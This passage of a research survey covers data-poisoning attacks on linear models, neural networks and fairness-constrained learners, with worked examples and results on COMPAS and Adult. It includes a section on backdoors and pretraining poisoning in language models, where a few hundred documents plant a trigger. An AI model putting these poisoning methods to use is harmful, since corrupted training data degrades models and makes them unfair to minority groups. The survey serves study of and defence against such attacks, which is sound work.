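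The error rate without poison predicts vulnerability poorly. On Adult, the census data set, that error is by far the highest, but poisoning barely increases it. For the filtered version of Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3 percent of emails closest to the decision boundary. The clean model made almost no mistakes on the filtered data, yet poisoning did slightly more damage than it had before the filtering.

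The last two columns contain their explanation. A linear model with weights $w$ gives each record a score $w^\top x$ and compares it with a threshold. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. The size of the allowed region is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned record could have. If the classes are far apart and tightly clustered, few records lie near the boundary, so moving it a little causes few mistakes. If the allowed region is small, no single poisoned record can move the boundary very much.

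The size of the region also appears in an upper limit on the damage. For an SVM, whose loss is at least 1 on every record it misclassifies,

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; \bar L(\theta_c) + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{Size})$$

where $\bar L(\theta_c)$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data. This follows from the min-max attack's upper limit, $\min_\theta U(\theta)$, with the clean model's parameters put into $U$. The clean model's loss on any allowed record is at most $1 + \text{Size}$. If the clean loss is 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a region of size 2 limits the error to 14 percent, while a region of size 20 limits it only to 68 percent.

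Suya and colleagues worked out the exact best attack for a simplified case with one feature, where each class follows a bell curve with the same spread. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels. This either shifts the boundary or, if the range is wide enough, reverses the model so it predicts the opposite class on each side. When the class means are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3 percent without poison and 97.7 percent after a reversal. Wider separation makes a reversal more damaging but also harder to cause.

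Two more experiments fit the explanation. In one, a filter that removed outliers from Enron raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, and the attack then added 26 points of error instead of 32. In the other, linear models learned to tell trucks from ships using features from networks of varying quality. Better features were associated with higher ratios and less damage, with a correlation of −0.98.

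The evidence is still a correlation across only seven data sets, of which three are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. Adult fits the correlation only because the ratios in the table exclude test records that the clean model already misclassified. On all test records, the ratios tracked Adult's final error rather than the increase in error.

### Small groups under an unconstrained learner

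Adult's resistance to poisoning is measured by overall accuracy, which can hide large losses in small groups. If a group of 50 people in a test set of 10,000 loses 60 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks designed to exploit this. It measures target damage, the increase in error within the chosen group, and collateral damage, the increase in error among everyone else.

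The attacker doesn't know the training data and has only a separate sample from the same source. The attacker picks a group, either by listing attributes such as race, sex and education or by running a clustering algorithm, and then adds real records from that group with flipped labels. The number of added records ranges from half the group's size to twice its size.

On the Adult dataset, the attacked model was a small neural network with 83.7 percent accuracy. About 48 poisoned records raised error by 66.7 points in the most vulnerable cluster, and the average increase across the five most vulnerable clusters was 36.7 points. When the number of poisoned records equaled the targeted group's size, accuracy outside the group fell by an average of 1.4 points. Groups defined by attributes were harder to attack, but accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates still fell from 91.4 to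 76.7 percent.

These are the worst results among many small groups, so chance probably inflates them somewhat. For the worst group defined by attributes, doubling the poison reduced the damage from 47 to 25 points. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the irregular training of neural networks, though small test groups could also produce them.

They also proved that some learners can't avoid the problem. Suppose the data consist of $k$ separate groups, and the learner decides how to label each group using only that group's records. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training records. If an attacker adds an equal number of records to that group with the opposite labels, the learner can't tell which half is genuine. For 10,000 records in 100 groups, this takes at most 100 poisoned records. The argument doesn't cover developers with extra information, such as a carefully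 checked validation set for each group.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) used the stronger model-targeted attack on 4,338 groups of low-income people in Adult. The attacker's goal was to make an SVM misclassify at least half of a group. The clean model already did so for 1,602 groups. For the other 2,736, the amount of poison needed varied widely, and neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the amount well.

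The best predictor was how much the loss on the clean data has to rise for a model to misclassify the group. The same quantity appears in the convergence theorem for the model-targeted attack. The rise is small when a model can misclassify the group without changing its other predictions much, because few clean records then count against the change. A group that closely resembles other people with the same label is harder to attack, because the attacker has to outweigh their records too.

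### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have raised estimates of how much damage poisoning does to neural networks, most clearly in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. For regression on tabular data without a defense, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* also reports larger errors for neural networks than for linear regression.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, studied networks that are already trained on many tables and predict new rows from labeled examples supplied at the time of use. They gave two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labeled rows of network traffic and asked them to detect intrusions. The damage depended heavily on what the attacker could do:

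- Choosing real, correctly labeled rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when these made up 20 percent of the examples.
- Relabeling malicious rows as harmless had little effect at 10 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy was 98.9 percent for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2 percent for TabICL, with large variation between runs for the latter.
- Ten rows with a trigger and a false label were enough for a backdoor that worked 96 percent of the time on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 percent on TabICL.

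The attacker in the first result is much like the one in adversarial sampling, but the result doesn't show that such attackers are harmless. Nassiri and colleagues ranked the rows by a fixed rule instead of optimizing the selection against the model, and the task was easy enough that the models were rarely wrong.

For language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures general damage as the increase in perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts clean text. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, a small amount of a given poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the poisoning ratio $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage should grow as $\varepsilon^2$, and doubling the poison should quadruple it. In the training runs, the damage instead followed a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$ that changed with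 model size and training stage. Damage measured at one poisoning ratio is therefore hard to extrapolate to another.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested backdoors in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The study does not show that so few documents could lower a model's general accuracy, and it did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

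A likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poison. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy must outweigh the clean examples, and more clean data makes that harder. Backdoor success can vary while accuracy stays the same. In one set of experiments with 5 percent poison in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), a stronger trigger raised the success rate from 10 to 92 percent while accuracy on clean data stayed at 93 percent.

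The damage also depends on the clean data and the later stages of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poison planted in public discussions made models favor an answer chosen by the attacker. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of this effect and the largest kept less than 15 percent.

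### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To isolate the effect of a fairness constraint, an experiment has to change the constraint and nothing else.

The unconstrained and fair models need the same clean training records, features and test set, ideally over several random splits. An unconstrained model on Adult and a fair model on Enron would differ by about 30 points for reasons unrelated to fairness. The comparison should also include both models' accuracy without poison, because the fairness constraint may already have lowered the fair model's accuracy.

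Experiments being compared should match in both the number of poisoned records and the size of the training set, since neither the count nor the percentage is enough alone. The share of poison within each group matters too. Adding 100 poisoned records to a training set of 2,000 gives a poisoning ratio of 0.05, but if all of them go into a group with 100 genuine records, half of that group is poison.

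The attacker must have the same options against both models: choosing real records, flipping their labels or inventing new records, all within the same allowed region. They also need equal knowledge of both, so if they know the fair model's constraint and tolerance, they should know the unconstrained model's loss and penalties.

**Attack strength** is the hardest condition to meet, because using the same poison on both models can bias the comparison. Poison optimized against an unconstrained model may do less damage to the fair one only because it transfers poorly. Likewise, poison designed around the fairness gap may do less damage to the unconstrained model only because it was designed for the fair one. A sounder test optimizes the attack separately for each model, with similar computation, and reports the most damaging result from several attacks.

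Even then, the measured damage is only a lower bound on what poisoning could do to each model. If the best attack found does 10 points of damage to a fair model and 5 to an unconstrained one, a better attack on the unconstrained model could reverse the order. Four different attacks gave similar results on unconstrained linear models, which makes a large hidden weakness less likely but does not rule one out.

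## How the attacks were adapted to fairness-constrained learners

Researchers have adapted poisoning attacks to study fairness in two ways. Some left the learner unconstrained and changed the attacker's goal to making the model treat groups unequally. Others attacked learners with a fairness constraint, mostly still aiming to lower accuracy. Only the second kind of attack can show directly whether a constraint makes a model more or less vulnerable.

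### Gradient attacks that aim for unfairness

If the learner is unconstrained, the implicit gradient still describes how a poisoned record changes the trained parameters, so the attacker only needs a new objective $A(\theta)$ that measures unfairness. The fairness gap itself is unsuitable because it stays constant until a decision flips, so these attacks use smooth substitutes.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed a gradient attack of this kind. It worked with full access to the model, and also when they designed the poison against a substitute model and transferred it. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, write its objective as

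$$A(\theta) = \sum_{\text{disadvantaged}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \frac{n_d}{n_a} \sum_{\text{advantaged}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $n_d$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of people in the two groups. If the disadvantaged group has 100 people and the advantaged group has 1,000, a mistake about a disadvantaged person counts ten times as much. In this form, though, the objective also rises when the model gets worse for both groups equally, so it targets unfairness only indirectly.

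Mehrabi and colleagues proposed an objective that measures unfairness more directly. Let $z_i$ be 1 for an advantaged person and 0 for a disadvantaged one, let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$, and let $\theta^\top x_i$ be the score that a linear model gives person $i$. The attacker maximizes

$$A(\theta) = \ell_{\text{acc}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i$$

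The first term is the ordinary loss on test data. The second is the covariance between group and score, which equals $\bar z(1 - \bar z)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores. The covariance is linear in the parameters, so it has a useful derivative everywhere, but a few extreme scores can raise it without changing any decisions.

The attacker starts with two real records, a positively labeled one from an advantaged person and a negatively labeled one from a disadvantaged person, and copies them until the poison budget is used up. The attacker then applies the influence attack described earlier, with this new objective, to adjust the features of both records.

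Mehrabi and colleagues tested this attack on German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. It increased unfairness more than any other attack they tried. An influence attack designed only to lower accuracy was very effective at doing so but affected fairness much less. Their attack also outperformed the objective of Solans and colleagues. However, they ran that objective inside their own optimization procedure, so the result compares objectives rather than complete attacks.

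### Attacks on fairness without gradients

Mehrabi and colleagues also designed a faster attack, called anchoring, that needs no gradients. The attacker picks an advantaged person with a negative label and places poisoned records with positive labels nearby, in the same group. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a positive label and places poisoned records with negative labels near them, again in the same group. The model then tends to approve more people who resemble the first target and reject more who resemble the second.

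The attacker can choose the targets at random or pick people with many similar neighbors, so that each poisoned record affects more predictions. In the experiments, the distance between each poisoned record and its target was zero, so before any correction for the outlier filter, each poisoned record was a real record with its label flipped. An attacker limited to adversarial labeling could also produce such records.

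Chan and Tong (2025) went further in *Adversarial Bias* with an attack that works on any type of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbor models. Their Proportional Fairness Attack pushes the model toward predicting the positive label for everyone in the advantaged group and the negative label for everyone else. A model that predicts this way has demographic parity and equalized odds gaps of 1, the maximum.

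They proved that this is possible for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. It multiplies the frequency of each label by the frequency of each feature value among records with that label, and predicts the label with the larger product. The attacker adds advantaged people with positive labels and disadvantaged people with negative labels, keeps the two labels equally common, and draws the other features at random. As the poison accumulates, group membership comes to predict the label almost perfectly and the other features stop predicting it, until the classifier's predictions depend only on the group.

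The proof places no limit on the amount of poison, so the practical attack chooses records more carefully:

1. Train a substitute model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Choose the group for the next batch by estimating which choice would increase the disparity more.
3. Find people in that group whose predictions do not yet match the goal, such as advantaged people whom the model rejects.
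4. Add copies of their records with the label that matches their group.

The attacker repeats this to build 100 candidate data sets, then keeps the one that best balances unfairness and accuracy on held-out data. The table shows the changes on COMPAS, in percentage points, when the attacker adds as many poisoned records as there are clean ones ($\varepsilon = 1$). For anchoring, it gives results for the version with random targets, using the most unfair of its candidate data sets.

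| Model | Anchoring: equalized odds gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Proportional attack: equalized odds gap | Proportional attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +37.3 | −6.5 | +77.5 | −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +66.5 | −13.4 | +77.0 | −28.1 |
| Decision tree | −3.6 | −1.7 | +77.5 | −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbors | +5.3 | −5.5 | +15.9 | −4.4 |

Anchoring made the decision tree slightly fairer, while the new attack made it far less fair. In 4 of the 12 combinations of data set and model type, the fairness gap reached 1. At this ratio, accuracy fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy. A fully successful attack on COMPAS must greatly reduce accuracy, because a model that predicted only from gender would be right for about 51 percent of the people in the training data.

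Both Mehrabi et al. and Chan and Tong attacked models without fairness constraints. A learner that strictly enforced demographic parity could never return the model that Chan and Tong aim for, because that model's demographic parity gap is 1 whatever the training labels are. To harm a constrained learner, an attacker has to find poisoned data that either does damage while the constraint is satisfied or makes the constraint itself do damage.

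### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Chang and colleagues designed their attacks for a learner that enforces equalized odds. They began with the simplification behind the min-max attack, which replaces the loss on future data with the total loss on clean and poisoned records. They then replaced the constraint with a penalty on the fairness gap:

$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) + \lambda\,\Delta(\theta, D_c \cup D_p)$$

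The attacker chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$. Replacing the fairness constraint with a penalty is reasonable because raising the penalized minimum also raises a lower bound on the fair learner's training loss. The best model that meets the tolerance $\delta$ has a penalty of at most $\lambda\delta$, so its loss is at least the penalized minimum minus $\lambda\delta$. Since $\lambda\delta$ does not depend on the poison, the attacker can ignore it and use the same poison against learners with different tolerances.

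As with the min-max attack, a high training loss may come mainly from the poisoned points themselves, so the attacker still has to train a fair model on the poisoned data to measure the harm.

### Scoring each record as if it were copied

The min-max attack picks records one at a time, which works because each record adds its own loss to the total. The fairness gap is not a sum of this kind, so Chang and colleagues approximate it by imagining that the attacker spends the whole budget on copies of a single record, then averaging over the poisoned records:

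$$\Delta(\theta, D_c \cup D_p) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \Delta\big(\theta,\, D_c \cup \{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}\big)$$

where $\{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}$ means $\varepsilon n$ copies of the record. Each candidate then has a score of its own:

$$\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\Delta\big(\theta,\, D_c \cup \{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}\big)$$

The copies exist only in the calculation. The attacker adds the record with the highest score once, then scores the remaining candidates again.

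The earlier example of a lender with 150 applicants and an equalized odds gap of 20 points shows which records score well. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker scores each candidate record as if 15 copies of it had been added to the data.

| Record copied 15 times | Rate that changes | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, defaulted, approved by the model | B's false positive rate, 40% to 62.5% | 42.5 points |
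| Group B, repaid, rejected by the model | B's true positive rate, 72% to 45% | 35 points |
| Group A, repaid, rejected by the model | A's true positive rate, 80% to 64% | 20 points |
| Group A, defaulted, approved by the model | A's false positive rate, 20% to 41.8% | 8 points |

The model misclassifies all four records. If it is equally confident in each mistake, the min-max attack ranks them equally. The new score is higher for records from group B, where the same number of copies changes the rates more because each subgroup has only 25 people. It is also higher for mistakes that widen the gap between the groups. Copies of a group A defaulter whom the model approves would narrow the gap between the two false positive rates.

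The approximation is less accurate when the poison mixes different kinds of record. Suppose the attacker adds eight defaulters from group B whom the model approves and seven from group A whom it rejects. The formula gives a gap of 34.5 points, but the true gap is 37.5, because the two kinds of record move the rates in opposite directions.

The score can also fail when the budget is large. On Adult at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the attacker imagines adding more than 3,000 copies, while the clean data contain only about 2,943 people with positive labels. The copies would outnumber any positive subgroup, so the score hardly favors the smallest one. Chang and colleagues give this as a reason their labeling attack did not grow steadily stronger on Adult as they added poison.

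### Algorithms 1 and 2

Chang and colleagues propose two algorithms that use this score. Both follow the same loop as the min-max attack. In each round, the attacker adds the allowed record with the highest score, then updates the parameters with one gradient step.

The algorithms differ only in the gradient step. In Algorithm 1, the attacker takes a step that lowers the clean loss, the new record's loss and the penalized gap together, so the parameters follow an approximation of the fair model. In Algorithm 2, the attacker leaves the gap out of this step, so the parameters follow an unconstrained model as a substitute for the fair one, and the gap affects only the choice of records. With $\lambda = 0$, the gap also disappears from the score, and Algorithm 2 becomes the earlier min-max attack.

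Algorithm 2 attacks a fair model by following an unfair one. It only has to calculate the fairness gap, so it can use the exact count of mistakes. Algorithm 1 has to differentiate the gap, and it may converge to parameters far from those of the real fair model or fail to converge. Chang and colleagues found that Algorithm 2 was the stronger attack on COMPAS, and they attribute this to its use of the exact gap.

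The two algorithms also use different penalty weights. For Algorithm 1, Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $\varepsilon$ on COMPAS and $0.1\varepsilon$ on Adult, because its approximate gap can fall outside 0 to 1 and a large weight would magnify the error. For Algorithm 2 they used $100\varepsilon$, which makes the score proportional to $\ell + 100\Delta$. In the lender example, the difference between the top two candidates' gaps (42.5 and 35 points) then counts as much as 7.5 units of loss. A prediction that gives the true label a probability of 0.1 percent has a loss of 6.9, so the gap largely decides which records the attacker picks.

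### What the guarantee covers

Algorithm 1 has a guarantee like that of the min-max attack. Let $M(D_p)$ be the lowest penalized loss that any model can achieve on the clean data and the poison, with the copied-record approximation in place of the true gap. Let $M^*$ be the highest value of $M$ that any allowed poison could produce. Chang and colleagues proved that the poison from Algorithm 1 satisfies

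$$M^* - M(D_p) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}$$

where regret has the same meaning as before. This is useful only if the average regret shrinks as the attacker adds records, which the proof establishes when both the loss and the fairness gap are convex. The right-hand side is then at most $3Gd/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, where $d$ bounds the distance between any two allowed sets of parameters and $G$ bounds the size of the gradients.

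The real gap counts mistakes and is not convex, so Chang and colleagues replace it with a relaxation:

$$\tilde\Delta(\theta, D) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|R_{+,A} - R_{+,B}\big| + \big|R_{-,A} - R_{-,B}\big|\Big)$$

Here $R_{+,A}$ is the average of a linear loss over the people in group A with positive labels, and the other three terms are defined similarly. For an SVM, the linear loss is $(1 - \theta^\top x)/2$, so the relaxation compares average scores instead of error rates. Each difference is linear in the parameters, so its absolute value is convex.

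The attack is therefore guaranteed to be nearly optimal for an objective that has a fixed penalty, uses imaginary copies, replaces decisions with average scores, and includes the poison's own loss in the total. This does not ensure that the attack is close to the most damaging one against a real fair learner. The experiments also use a constant step size, while the $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ bound needs steps that shrink. Algorithm 2 has no guarantee.

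### Measuring a record's added effect

Van and colleagues object that the imaginary copies and the weights in Chang and colleagues' score are heuristics, which may not identify the records that do most to increase unfairness. Their score uses the gap after adding a single copy of the candidate to the clean data and all the poison chosen so far:

$$\alpha\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\Delta\big(\theta,\, D_c \cup D_p \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)$$

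In the lender example, the first defaulter from group B whom the model approves raises the gap by 2.3 points, from 20 to 22.3. If the model's decisions stay the same, the fifteenth such record adds only about 1 point. The attacker can therefore see when one kind of record is losing its effect and switch to another. Chang and colleagues' score compares every candidate with the clean data alone, so earlier poison affects it only through the changing parameters.

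The attacker sets the weight $\alpha$ between 0, where only the fairness gap counts, and 1, where only prediction loss counts. Van and colleagues put the two on the same scale with a factor $\gamma$, the ratio of prediction loss to fairness loss on clean data. In Algorithm 1, $\lambda$ determines both how strictly the imagined lender enforces fairness and how much weight the attacker gives the fairness gap. Van and colleagues separate these choices by using $\lambda$ only to update the model.

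Their attacker also starts from a better approximation of the victim model. They train a penalized model on clean data for 2,000 steps before choosing any poison, then update it on all the clean and poisoned records after each addition. For equalized odds, the update uses the same relaxation as Algorithm 1. For demographic parity, which Chang and colleagues did not cover, it uses the covariance between group and score, as in the attack by Mehrabi and colleagues.

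In their experiments, Van and colleagues altered the candidate records only modestly, flipping the labels of a random 15 percent or one yes-or-no feature in each. The attack was fast because it needs only one model update per poisoned record. On COMPAS at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, choosing the records took 8.8 seconds, compared with 1,138 seconds for a min-max attack and 5,503 for the KKT attack. Van and colleagues do not prove a counterpart to the regret guarantee.

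### The least corruption that cancels a constraint

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, asked how much data an attacker must change to make a fair learner return a particular model. Their attacker can flip labels and group memberships but cannot alter other features or add records. The learner returns the most accurate classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity. The classifier does not use group membership as an input.

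They have an exact answer when the target is the model that the lender would have chosen without any constraint. Consider only the people who would repay, and let each letter be a share of the whole data set:

- $p$ is the share in group A whom the target model rejects.
- $q$ is the share in group A whom it approves.
- $r$ is the share in group B whom it rejects.
- $s$ is the share in group B whom it approves.

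If the unconstrained model is the only one with the lowest error, the smallest share of the data that the attacker must change is

$$\frac{|ps - qr|}{\max(p + r,\; q + s)}$$

Suppose $p = 0.02$, $q = 0.08$, $r = 0.12$ and $s = 0.28$. The true positive rates are 80 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B, so the model violates equal opportunity. The numerator is $|0.0056 - 0.0096| = 0.004$ and the denominator is 0.36, which gives 0.011, or 1.1 percent of the data. In a data set of 10,000 people, the attacker takes 111 people in group B who would repay but whom the model rejects, and records them as members of group A.

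| | Group A rejected | Group A approved | Group A true positive rate | Group B rejected | Group B approved | Group B true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 800 | 80% | 1,200 | 2,800 | 70% |
| After | 311 | 800 | 72% | 1,089 | 2,800 | 72% |

Flipping group memberships changes neither the labels nor the predictions, so every classifier's error stays the same. The unconstrained model still has the lowest error and now also appears perfectly fair, so the fair learner returns it. The attacker could instead have equalized the rates by moving approved people from group A to group B, but that would have meant changing 2.9 percent of the data. Jo and colleagues proved that no combination of label and group flips can do better than the formula.

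The attack needs fewer changes when the initial unfairness is small or when one group has few people with positive labels. If group A were half as large in the example, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.04$ and the other shares unchanged, the attacker would need to change only about 0.6 percent of the data.

For other targets, Jo and colleagues give lower and upper limits that may be far apart. With two or more features, infinitely many linear classifiers are perfectly fair, and the learner picks the most accurate one, so the attacker must make the target look both fair and accurate. The attacker first flips labels until the target has the lowest error, then flips group memberships until it appears fair. This lets the attacker aim for an inaccurate model but requires changing more data.

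An attack that steers a fair learner toward the unconstrained model removes the benefit of the constraint without lowering accuracy. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic data, where an unconstrained logistic regression had 88 percent accuracy and a fairness gap of 0.19, measured between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. They flipped the group membership of 3.2 percent of the training records. A standard fair learner's gap rose from 0.05 to 0.14, and its accuracy rose from 79 to 85 percent. Another fair learner, designed to tolerate corrupted data, had the same accuracy and gap as the unconstrained model after the attack. Chang and colleagues' sampling attack left both learners' gaps at 0.03 or less and lowered their accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

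## Experiments comparing fair and unconstrained models under attack

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fairness constraints make a model easier to poison. They attacked fair and unconstrained models trained on the same records. On COMPAS, adding one chosen record for every ten clean ones lowered an unconstrained model's accuracy by 6 percentage points and a fair model's by 20. The finding that the fair model lost more accuracy holds up against most objections, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how they prepared the data.

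### Data and models

COMPAS has 5,278 records of defendants from two racial groups, and the model predicts whether each will reoffend. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the model predicts whether each person has a high income, with gender as the protected attribute. Every model was a logistic regression. Chang and colleagues trained the fair models to satisfy equalized odds, using either the reductions approach, with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.01, or post-processing, with a tolerance of 0. They averaged the results over 100 runs on COMPAS and 50 on Adult.

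Logistic regression reaches only 66.6 percent accuracy on the original COMPAS data, compared with 53 percent for a model that gives everyone the more common label. To leave more accuracy for an attack to reduce, Chang and colleagues trained an SVM on all the data and removed the records with the highest loss, 40 percent of COMPAS and 10 percent of Adult. They drew the training and test sets from the remaining records, on which logistic regression reached about 94 percent accuracy. They put the removed records, which they call hard examples, into the pool from which the attacker chooses poison.

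| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training records | 2,111 | 15,385 |
| Test records | 528 | 6,594 |
| Records in the attacker's pool | 2,639 | 26,863 |
| Share of the pool that is hard examples | 80% | 18% |

### Accuracy under attack

These are test accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For each model, the table gives the result of the most damaging attack of each kind.

| | Unconstrained | Fair, $\delta = 0.1$ | Fair, $\delta = 0.01$ | Fair, $\delta = 0$ |
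|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no attack | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| COMPAS, adversarial sampling | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS, adversarial labeling | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Adult, no attack | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Adult, adversarial sampling | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Adult, adversarial labeling | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The fair models lost more accuracy than the unconstrained model in every row. The column for $\delta = 0.1$ is especially informative because a constraint this loose did not reduce accuracy on clean data. On Adult, the unconstrained model's fairness gap on test data was only 0.07, so the constraint probably had nothing to correct until the training data was poisoned. The sampling attack still lowered this fair model's accuracy by 2 points, compared with 0.3 for the unconstrained model.

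Chang and colleagues also conclude that exact fairness leads to the largest drop. On COMPAS, the exactly fair model had the lowest final accuracy, but its drop under adversarial sampling was 16.6 points, smaller than the 20.4 points with $\delta = 0.01$. These two models also come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance. Between the two reductions models, which do isolate it, the tighter tolerance raised the drop from 13.4 to 20.4 points.

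Adversarial sampling had a much smaller effect on Adult than on COMPAS, partly because accuracy had less room to fall. About 81 percent of Adult's clean training records have negative labels, so a model that rejects everyone is right about 81 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for COMPAS is 61 percent. With $\delta = 0.01$, adversarial sampling removed about 63 percent of the fair model's advantage over this trivial model on COMPAS and 16 percent on Adult. Adversarial labeling removed the entire advantage on Adult.

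At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the fair models' accuracy on COMPAS fell close to the trivial model's. The unconstrained model lost about 10 percentage points, and under adversarial labeling it lost hardly more than at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### Fairness on new data

The attacks also undid much of the fairness that the constraint was supposed to provide. On COMPAS, adversarial sampling had these effects on the equalized odds gap in the test data:

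| | Unconstrained | Fair, $\delta = 0.1$ | Fair, $\delta = 0.01$ | Fair, $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Most harmful attack | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

After the attack, every model trained with a fairness constraint was less fair than the unconstrained model, and stricter constraints widened the gap. The learner had equalized the groups' error rates on a training set that no longer resembled the test set, so it corrected for unfairness that existed only in the poisoned data and made the model less fair to real people.

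On Adult, sampling raised the gap from 0.04 to 0.12 with $\delta = 0.01$ and from 0.03 to 0.19 with exact fairness, while the unconstrained model's gap stayed at about 0.06. The attacks that hurt accuracy most did not always hurt fairness most. The labeling attack lowered the two strictest models' accuracy to about 81 percent but left them with an average gap of only 0.09. Low accuracy can coincide with a small gap because a model that rejects everyone treats both groups alike.

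### Why a few records do so much damage

The vulnerability comes from the size of the smallest subgroup, where a subgroup is everyone with the same group and label. Only 7.2 percent of the clean COMPAS training records, or about 152, are for minority-group members with positive labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attacker may add 211 records, more than the whole subgroup. The most effective attack on COMPAS placed most of its poisoned records in this subgroup.

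Suppose the attacker puts all 211 records in this subgroup, and the model gets every clean record right and every poisoned one wrong.

| People with positive labels | Clean records | Poisoned records | True positive rate on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 671 | 0 | 100% |
| Minority group | 152 | 211 | 42% |

An unconstrained learner can keep the same classifier, because the poison causes only 211 mistakes in 2,322 records. Equalized odds does not allow the resulting 58-point gap between the groups' true positive rates. The learner can close the gap by fitting the poisoned records, but it then misclassifies clean records that resemble them. Or it can misclassify people in the majority group until their true positive rate is also 42 percent, which adds about 390 mistakes, or 18 percent of the clean data.

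This calculation is simplified, but it comes close to what happened. When Chang and colleagues trained an unconstrained model on the poisoned data, its fairness gap on that data was 0.54, compared with 0.30 when the added records were chosen at random. The two strictest models lost 20.4 and 16.6 points of accuracy, which is also close to 18.

The learners closed the gap in different ways. The reductions model with $\delta = 0.01$ partly fitted the poisoned records. It classified about 20 percent of them correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and nearly 40 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, while its accuracy on the clean training records fell. The unconstrained model classified almost none of its poisoned records correctly, but those records came from a different attack, designed for that model.

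The post-processed model was about as inaccurate on the poisoned records as the unconstrained model, and its extra loss of accuracy was on clean records. Under the same poison, the two models were equally accurate for the minority group, so the extra loss fell on the majority group, whose predictions post-processing had made worse to match the minority group's. The reductions models also lost more accuracy in the majority group than in the minority group, whereas the unconstrained model lost more in the minority group.

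On Adult, the smallest subgroup is women with high incomes, who have only about 400 clean training records. The attacker's pool contains only about 1,180 such women, and slightly more than half of them are hard examples. A sampling attacker runs out of these women at $\varepsilon = 0.077$ and then has to add people from other subgroups, which Chang and colleagues found did no further harm.

### The hard examples

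The way the data was prepared probably exaggerates the danger of adversarial sampling. The attacker's records are supposed to come from the same source as the clean data, but on COMPAS, four-fifths of the pool is records that the filter removed from that source. Their labels are real but contradict the pattern in the filtered data, so adding one of these records has much the same effect as adding an ordinary record with a flipped label.

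The results are consistent with this. On COMPAS, where the pool is mostly hard examples, sampling reduced the accuracy of the model with $\delta = 0.01$ almost as much as labeling did (to 73.1 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for labeling). On Adult, where hard examples are much scarcer, accuracy was 91.7 percent under sampling and 80.9 percent under labeling.

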